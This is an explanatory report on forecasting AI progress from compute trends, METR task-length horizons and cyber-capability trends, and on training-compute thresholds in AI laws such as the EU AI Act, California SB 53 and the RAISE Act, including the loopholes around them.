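When forecasts from scale are not available, governments use trends over time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that such models can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend as well. The Institute described the acceleration in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

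The two estimates give very different amounts of warning. The length of tasks that models can handle grows 2.8 times a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a bank's security team expects to be in trouble when models can handle tasks eight times as long as they can now, it has two years to prepare on the first estimate. On the second it has 14 months, or less if the next model is above the trend line.

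The trend correctly showed that models were getting steadily better at attacking computer systems, so testers knew they would need harder tests. But the abilities arrived sooner than the trend predicted, and nothing in the chart indicated that they would. A line fitted to release dates combines the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and heavier computation at the time of use. If a developer speeds up any one of these, the trend steepens, and outsiders find out when they test the new model. They can't easily separate the causes afterwards either, since OpenAI no longer publishes the compute behind its models.

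A trend also covers only the tasks the testers chose. It can show that models will soon complete longer versions of familiar attacks, but a new kind of attack would not appear on it until someone added a task for it. The trend also cannot show which company's model will be the first to gain a given ability.

A trend is still useful for planning if the planner uses the fastest plausible rate and leaves room for a model that beats it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a defender who needs a year to prepare has to begin when the best models are at about a sixth of the level that would cause trouble. At 8 months, the same defender could wait until they are at just over a third of that level.

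## Forecasting when powerful AI will arrive

Forecasters have used scaling laws to estimate when someone will be able to train an AI powerful enough to transform the economy. They estimate how much effective compute such a system would need, then project how much the best-funded developer will have each year, based on its spending, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficient its algorithms are. The forecast date is the first year in which that developer has enough.

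Most of these forecasts concern transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines it as AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

Suppose that training such a system would take 10³² effective operations, counted with the algorithms of 2023. That is the central estimate of Matthew Barnett, a researcher then at Epoch AI, in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, and he allows an error of about a thousandfold either way. The largest training run at the time had used around 10²⁵ operations, so it was too small by a factor of ten million. If computation gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, spending grows 2.5 times and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year. The gap then closes after

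$$\frac{\log 10^{7}}{\log 11.25} \approx 6.7 \text{ years}$$

Counting from the start of 2023, that gives 2029. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay put.

| Change to the example | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25× | 6.7 | 2029 |
| Requirement is 1,000 times higher | 11.25× | 9.5 | 2032 |
| Algorithms improve 1.3× a year instead of 3× | 4.9× | 10.2 | 2033 |
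| Spending stays flat | 4.5× | 10.7 | 2033 |

An error in the growth rate can distort a forecast more than a thousandfold error in the compute requirement, because the growth rate is applied again every year. People still tend to argue most about the requirement, which sounds harder to estimate. Growth also can't continue at this pace forever. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and at 2.5-fold annual growth the largest run would cost about $580 billion by 2033.

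### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. Nobody had built transformative AI (TAI), so she estimated the computation it would require using six comparisons with nature, or anchors. One counted the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another the computation performed over the whole of evolution. A third started from the size of the human genome. The other three assumed that a transformative model would be a neural network, like today's language models, that runs on about as much computation as a brain. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra gave those three 65% of the weight and the lifetime anchor only 5%.

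For the neural network anchors, Cotra calculated

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model uses for each second of human-like thought. She set it at about 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, and she used that ratio to get about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. *H* is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs for one useful training example. The last term, *KP*^α, is the number of examples needed.

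That last term depends on the scaling law. Cotra set α to 0.8, based largely on OpenAI's 2020 paper, whose exponents for parameters and data (0.076 and 0.095) have that ratio. A model with ten times the parameters would therefore need about 6.3 times the data.

Cotra called the horizon *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but she suspected that a model would learn most of the job from much shorter stretches, because writing sensible English is a large part of it. But a transformative system might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the choice of *H* can change the estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude. Her median requirements ran from about 10³¹ operations for a short horizon to about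 10³⁸ for a long one. The scaling law matters much less. Changing α from 0.8 to 1, while keeping the data requirement for a model of GPT-3's size fixed, raises the requirement for her much larger model by a factor of 4.4.

The combined forecast gave a median date of 2052 in Cotra's report, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

#### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median earlier, from 2050 to 2040 according to the title of Stein-Perlman's post (2022). A reader of that post put Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2030 at about 15%. Her most important reason for the change was that she had lowered the bar. She had pictured an AI able to do nearly all the work of remote employees, including scientific research, but now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the faster progress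 would soon produce the rest. Such an AI would also need less ability to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, which made short horizons more plausible.

DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe pushed Cotra the other way, because scaling data and parameters equally makes α equal to 1. She had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data and therefore more compute. Readers found this odd, since Chinchilla had shown how to reach any given loss with less compute. Mathematically, the recipe raises the compute needed to train a model of a given size but lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss. One reader suggested that fixing the size was a mistake. A brain can't easily double its lifetime of experience, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with unlimited data. A smaller model trained on far more text might then match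 a brain.

The Chinchilla paper showed how to train large models well for less money, but under Cotra's framework this finding was a reason to expect powerful AI later, which is a weakness of the method.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI without using the human brain as a reference point. Their method, the Direct Approach, relies on a published scaling law for the entire compute requirement.

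They assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to watch 250 moves, on average, before they can tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Almost every game ends sooner, so the model must play about as well as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, because a Go program can be far better than any human and still be easy to recognise. So the compute needed for perfect imitation is an upper limit on the compute needed for competence, and a developer might find a way to reach competence with less.

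To turn this into a number, they start with DeepMind's formula. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the floor, *E*, measures how different its text is from human text. Statisticians know how quickly an ideal judge can detect a difference of a given size. To be 90% sure, starting from even odds, the judge needs on average about

$$k \approx \frac{1.76}{L - E}$$

tokens. With the corrected formula, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.16, so an ideal judge would need only 11 tokens. Human judges are much slower. Epoch AI's researchers guessed that they need about 53 times as many, with a plausible range from 10 to 290. On that guess, a person could identify Chinchilla's writing after about 600 tokens.

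Epoch AI used writing a scientific paper as its test of transformative ability. It assumed that a model would have to write between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens without being identified as a machine, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a log scale. At that midpoint, if human judges are 53 times slower than an ideal judge, the model's excess loss has to fall to 0.0044, about 1/35 of Chinchilla's. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that loss.

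Extrapolating this far makes the forecast very sensitive to the fitted constants. DeepMind's original unrounded fit gives about 6 × 10³⁴ operations, while Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit gives about 3 × 10³², roughly 200 times less. The two curves are nearly the same at Chinchilla's scale but diverge over the nine or more orders of magnitude beyond it. At the growth rate in the example above, the correction brings the date forward by a little over two years. *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method, also finds that the corrected fit gives an earlier date. Epoch AI's interactive model had used the published β of 0.28.

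Because the result is an upper limit, Epoch AI moved each estimate two-sevenths of the way back towards 10²⁵ operations on a logarithmic scale, so that 6 × 10³⁴ becomes about 10³². It then combined these estimates with ranges for spending, chips and algorithms, and limited how far each could go. It capped spending on one training run at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, and its 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. Such a long tail makes sense in a model with limits, because if spending and algorithms both reach theirs before the computing requirement is met, progress slows to the pace of better chips and a growing world economy.

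Epoch AI warned readers against taking these numbers as its researchers' overall view. Barnett went further in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, saying the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he thought existing models were probably worse. His doubts included the guess about human judges, which an experiment could replace, and the scaling law, which came from ordinary web text. A commenter raised the harder problem that AI companies may already have trained on most of the scientific papers they can get. Additional text from elsewhere could keep lowering a model's average loss without making it better at science.

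### Feedback from AI to AI research

Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, published a compute-centric model in 2023. It has the same structure as Cotra's, but its growth rates depend on what AI can already do. As AI systems take over some of the research on algorithms and chips, effective compute grows faster, which lets the next systems take over more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that adding this feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

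Davidson's model takes the compute requirement as an input, so a published scaling law affects its forecasts only by changing that input. One of Barnett's commenters entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations from the Direct Approach and got dates from 2029 to 2044. He then doubled the parameter for how much software improves in response to research effort, because he thought the higher value fitted the data better, and the range became 2027 to 2033. The later date moved by 11 years, more than twice as far as a thousandfold change in the compute requirement would move it at the growth rate in the example above.

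The feedback is hard to test on past data because it becomes strong only once AI does much of the research. All three models also assume that enough effective compute will produce the ability, which a scaling law for loss doesn't establish.

### Extending a trend over time

Much forecasting in 2025 and 2026 has extrapolated METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR calls this length the time horizon and measures it by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. METR found that the horizon at 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

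*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and a month of work, about 167 hours, is eight doublings longer. At one doubling every 218 days, a model should reach that horizon 4.8 years after o1, in late 2029. The calculation doesn't use compute, parameters or loss, so it doesn't need a scaling law. It also doesn't require guesses about the brain or human judges, and METR can check it against each new model.

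The drawback, as with the UK AI Security Institute's cyber trend, is that the line doesn't show what drives it. If the cause is compute and compute slows down, the line will be wrong. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how wrong it could be. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also takes compute. Training and experiments then both slow down when compute does. The resulting relationship is

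$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \varepsilon\,(1 + r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each *g* is a yearly growth rate in logarithms, ε is the effect of training compute on the horizon with algorithms held fixed, and *r* is the response of algorithms to experimental compute. The paper estimates ε at 0.454 and cites a value of 0.95 for *r*, so the horizon grows at 0.89 times the rate of compute. If a company's research compute quadruples every year, its time horizon doubles about every seven months, as METR observed. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes 14 months to double.

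Whitfill and colleagues tested the relationship by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizon within each group of results. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the smallest model got far more text per parameter than was efficient. When the researchers used DeepMind's scaling law to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, a single slope accounted for 95% of the variation. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

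They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

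The paper's key assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out the feedback in Davidson's model, in which AI researchers keep improving software even when compute stops growing. With human staff added to the paper's model, halving the growth of compute would cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. But the calculation no longer applies if AI can replace most of those staff. In its paper, METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

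Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026 METR listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A one-month horizon is about 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours, which would take ten months at the faster rate and two years at the old one. Either rate puts it before 2029. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues expect has not had time to happen, but the recent speed-up is hard to reconcile with their proportional rule unless research compute has also grown faster. Newer models also use more computation while answering, which the rule does not account for.

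### How the forecasts have fared

The compute-based medians have moved earlier, though they come from different methods and definitions.

| Forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 |
| Cotra's update, 2022 | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | 2029 |
| Davidson's model, 2023 | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, 2025 | 2030 |

No one can check these dates yet, but the growth rates behind the early ones have turned out too low. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten, which draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox. They anticipated the boom in data centres and came close on spending and chip prices, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by 200%. Growing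 effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the rate they expected and 12 years at the actual rate.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't optimise directly for a system nobody has built. Later research found that progress on old, easy targets understates progress at the frontier, where there is more left to improve.

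Critics had noticed some of this. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate report depended on a few rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period for powerful AI to arrive. He also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for algorithmic progress and chip prices. Her model gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that is now a typical median forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten.

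The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more basic objection, because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such change has come and that progress is still measurable in effective compute, which supports the framework. The 2030 date is weaker support, because Crox used growth rates already known by 2025 and the result matched what many forecasters already believed.

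*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems automating coding and then AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that progress had been slower than in the scenario, and that at the observed pace the takeoff to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected the takeoff to last about a year and Lifland about two. In April 2026 the group estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

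Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is among the earlier forecasts. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the chance of that at about 6%. The group's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that AI will be able to do month-long tasks at 80% reliability about four years after the post, assuming that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 170 days. The post expresses little confidence in extending the trend that far, partly because compute growth may be slowing by then.

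The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports forecasts at the slow end. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. These dates are later than those in the fast view partly because the Institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

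An earlier comparison, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, put growth rates predicted by participants in the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament into Epoch AI's model. These rates were more conservative than Epoch AI's, but the model still gave transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the same participants put the chance of that at under 20%, apparently because they didn't accept that reaching the compute requirement would be enough. Better estimates of chip prices or spending would not settle this deeper disagreement, and neither would scaling laws, because they were fitted to loss.

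### What people did with the forecasts

The documented effects are mostly on people's beliefs and on other forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the major funder Open Philanthropy, summarised Cotra's report in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* and called it the forecast he found "most informative" on the subject. This is evidence that a forecast built partly on a published scaling law influenced his thinking, but it doesn't show that he made any grant or hire earlier because of it.

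Cotra and the podcast host Daniel Filan discussed how such estimates should change people's behaviour in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). In the comments on her 2022 update, one reader argued that the main value of detailed timelines work was to expose disagreements about other things. Cotra partly agreed, but also saw value in showing outsiders that powerful AI could come soon and that the idea wasn't science fiction. Another reader argued that if AI will automate AI research before it does much else, making those research systems honest and transparent becomes more urgent. Evidence that anyone has acted sooner for these reasons is harder to find.

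A commenter in the same discussion argued that if compute is the main constraint on AI, governments have something they can control, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

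## Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous AI models have to specify which models they mean before anyone knows what those models can do. Several governments have therefore set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a law applies to a model or to the company that trains it. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶.

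### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, while capability and risk thresholds are based on what the model can do and how much harm it might cause. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold requires a developer to add stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

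Regulators care most about risk, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Koessler and her co-authors therefore advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Capability tests need a model to test, but a company can calculate a run's compute before training begins. A company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations knows months ahead that it will cross a 10²⁶ threshold, so a law can require it to notify the government and prepare tests. The test results then determine which safeguards the model needs.

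### The case for counting operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as a legal threshold. They argue that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models, but they call it a "crude proxy" for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

The most important premise behind compute thresholds is that a model's abilities rise with its training compute, which depends on scaling laws. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler add that as models become more capable, people use them more widely and rely on them more, so failures also do more harm. The early steps in this argument are the strongest, because loss is much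 easier to predict than abilities.

The case for a compute threshold also rests on practical premises. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A company that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, so evasion is partly self-defeating. Cloud providers can confirm how much computation a customer used without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers.

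#### Counting a training run

Suppose that a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the company gets only 35% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{26}$$

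The run passes the European threshold on the fourth day and the American states' threshold on the 34th. Utilisation is the least certain input, but the total would be well above 10²⁶ at either 30% (2.3 × 10²⁶) or 45% (3.5 × 10²⁶).

An auditor can check this result with Kaplan and colleagues' rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model that uses 1.5 trillion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens would also take 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the chip records and the model's design give very different totals, the auditor has reason to ask the company to explain the difference.

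In the same example, if a chip rents for $2 an hour, the whole run costs about $430 million, so 10²⁶ operations cost about $160 million and 10²⁵ cost about $16 million. A university group would not cross either threshold by accident, though a well-funded start-up could cross the lower one. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold each year.

#### Which operations count

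Regulators also have to decide whether to count computation after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving it out, although they cite estimates that later improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. They give three reasons. The published scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute only. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they mention for a general-purpose model. Many different companies also fine-tune the same model, so regulators would have to measure the compute repeatedly.

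The second reason is weaker now. By 2025 xAI appeared to be using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would be under a 10²⁶ threshold by Heim and Koessler's count but over it if both were included. California's SB 53 includes both, along with fine-tuning, and the EU AI Act also uses a cumulative total.

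### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold. The order targeted models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Because nobody had a technical test for that, it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. The interim threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A separate rule covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, the rated speed of the 100,000 chips in the example above.

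Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about planned training, describe how they protected the finished model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not forbid them to train or release models. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It identifies these models by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding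 this threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

In 2024, the California Legislature passed a stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have let a state agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models, with a minimum cost of $10 million. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), Newsom objected that the bill covered large models regardless of their risk, instead of risky models of every size. The experts he then consulted agreed that regulators should consider factors beyond size, such as risk evaluations and how widely people use a model.

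Newsom nevertheless signed a law with the same threshold a year later. Under SB 53, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train one. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), all frontier developers must publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular risk assessments. The revenue test was meant to address the concern about small companies, and the lighter duties addressed many of the other concerns.

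New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use the 10²⁶ threshold. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three states together in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) because all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that would have used training compute as one of several criteria.

| Text | Compute line | Effect of crossing it | Status |
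|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, share test results, secure the model | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with testing and reporting duties | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety framework and incident reports | Enacted |
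| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Safety framework and incident reports | Enacted |
| US order of June 2026 | None | | In force |

The federal order of June 2026 leaves the definition of a covered model to a classified benchmark process. Benchmarks measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does, but nobody outside the process can work out which models the order covers. With a compute threshold, anyone who knows a model's training compute can check whether it is above 10²⁶ operations.

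#### Where the laws rely on scaling laws

Executive Order 14110, the AI Act and SB 53 don't cite the OpenAI or DeepMind papers, but all three depend on the papers' central finding. The AI Act comes closest to stating this in Recital 111, which calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the law took effect. Executive Order 14110 used its compute threshold as a stopgap for a definition based on ability, which makes sense only if compute and ability are correlated.

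The California Legislature recognized that the link might weaken. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators also narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year, as the Governor of California's office (2025) explained, and the Legislature has to pass them for them to take effect.

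A regulator that can change the threshold can keep it up to date with the technology, but can also abuse that power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi reports that one early critic of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill modelled on the California and New York laws, conceded that it wouldn't kill open-source AI but thought it was awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would let a commission adjust the 10²⁶ compute threshold and would list it beside measures of company size, including revenue, research spending and number of AI staff.

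### What a fixed number means three years later

If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given ability by three every year, matching a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026 (10²⁶ ÷ 27). A model with the abilities that the 2023 order was meant to catch would then fall below both the American and the European thresholds. This result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, and published estimates of that rate vary.

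| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10²⁶ model of 2023 | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 year |

Only the slowest rate in the table leaves such a model above the European line, and none leaves it above the American one.

Training compute still tracks ability. On Ho and colleagues' figures, ten times the compute is worth about 1.3 years of better methods, so compute separates a model trained with 10²² operations from one trained with 10²⁶ very well. It is much worse at separating models within a factor of ten of each other, especially when developers trained them in different years. Disputes about legal thresholds are mostly about factors of ten.

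A legislator could lower the threshold each year to keep covering models of the same ability, but a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ in 2023 and kept pace with the most advanced models would have reached about 10²⁸ by 2026. One that held ability constant would have fallen to 3.7 × 10²⁴, more than 3,000 times lower.

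Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because models can then reach that ability with less compute. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody has seen or prepared for, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the leading models. Heim and Koessler would lower the threshold to account for algorithmic progress, and raise it if models above it turn out to be harmless or if the rules start to burden many less wealthy developers. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand attacks, since a model that could do great harm in 2023 might do less once hospitals and banks have better defences.

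A law could set its threshold in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better guide to risk but note that it is much harder to measure. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the adjustment after three years is 27-fold, and at 10× a year it is 1,000-fold. With estimates this far apart, a company could easily choose one that put its model below the threshold.

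### Objections and loopholes

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Small models kept outperforming much larger ones. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Seven months later, Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, outperformed it using about a fifth of the compute. Hooker preferred a threshold that moves with the range of models in use each year, combined with other measures of risk.

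Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the laws use compute for. The AI Act and the 2023 order required developers of large models to test and report, without treating larger models as more dangerous. A harmless model could then pass the tests. This is a fair answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and testing. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. Heim and Koessler would leave some of these to other laws, such as rules that apply to AI of any size in a particular field. For the most capable general-purpose models, though, the compute threshold has to catch nearly every dangerous one.

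Their answer on evasion is that using less compute generally means a weaker model. But some methods reduce the compute that a law counts without reducing ability by as much. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine four:

- Fine-tuning an existing model adds abilities for little extra compute.
- Model reuse means starting a new model from parts of an old one, so the new run is shorter.
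- Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it.
- Extra inference compute lets a model trained below the line perform like a larger one when someone uses it.

Distillation causes a similar problem, because the small model's own total includes none of the large model's training.

Counting rules can close some of these gaps. If the law adds up the compute from every stage of training, including the original run, fine-tuning and expansion no longer help a company stay under the threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on the provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent more than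 $5 million on it.

A training compute threshold can't account for capabilities a model gains from extra inference compute, because its training compute stays the same. Testers have to evaluate the model with as much inference compute as a determined user might buy. This is another reason to require capability tests for models above the threshold, but those tests would miss models below it.

### The dispute of late 2026

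In late 2026 Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic, questioned whether the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations still covered the leading models. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less training compute than that.

If McCandlish is right, SB 53 doesn't treat most of the year's models from a leading company as frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer with general duties if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But SB 53 requires a transparency report before the release of a new frontier model, so it would not require one for the others. McCandlish has an interest in the matter because Anthropic is proposing new rules, though his statement also exposes the company to more regulation.

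Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for regulating large AI developers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the framework behind the company's draft federal bill. It would cover only developers of models above the threshold whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and admit outside evaluators. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably and soon cause a disaster, meaning over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion.

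The proposal therefore uses compute as Heim and Koessler recommend. The 10²⁵ threshold and the spending tests identify the companies it covers, and a court can halt a model only on evidence of a specific risk.

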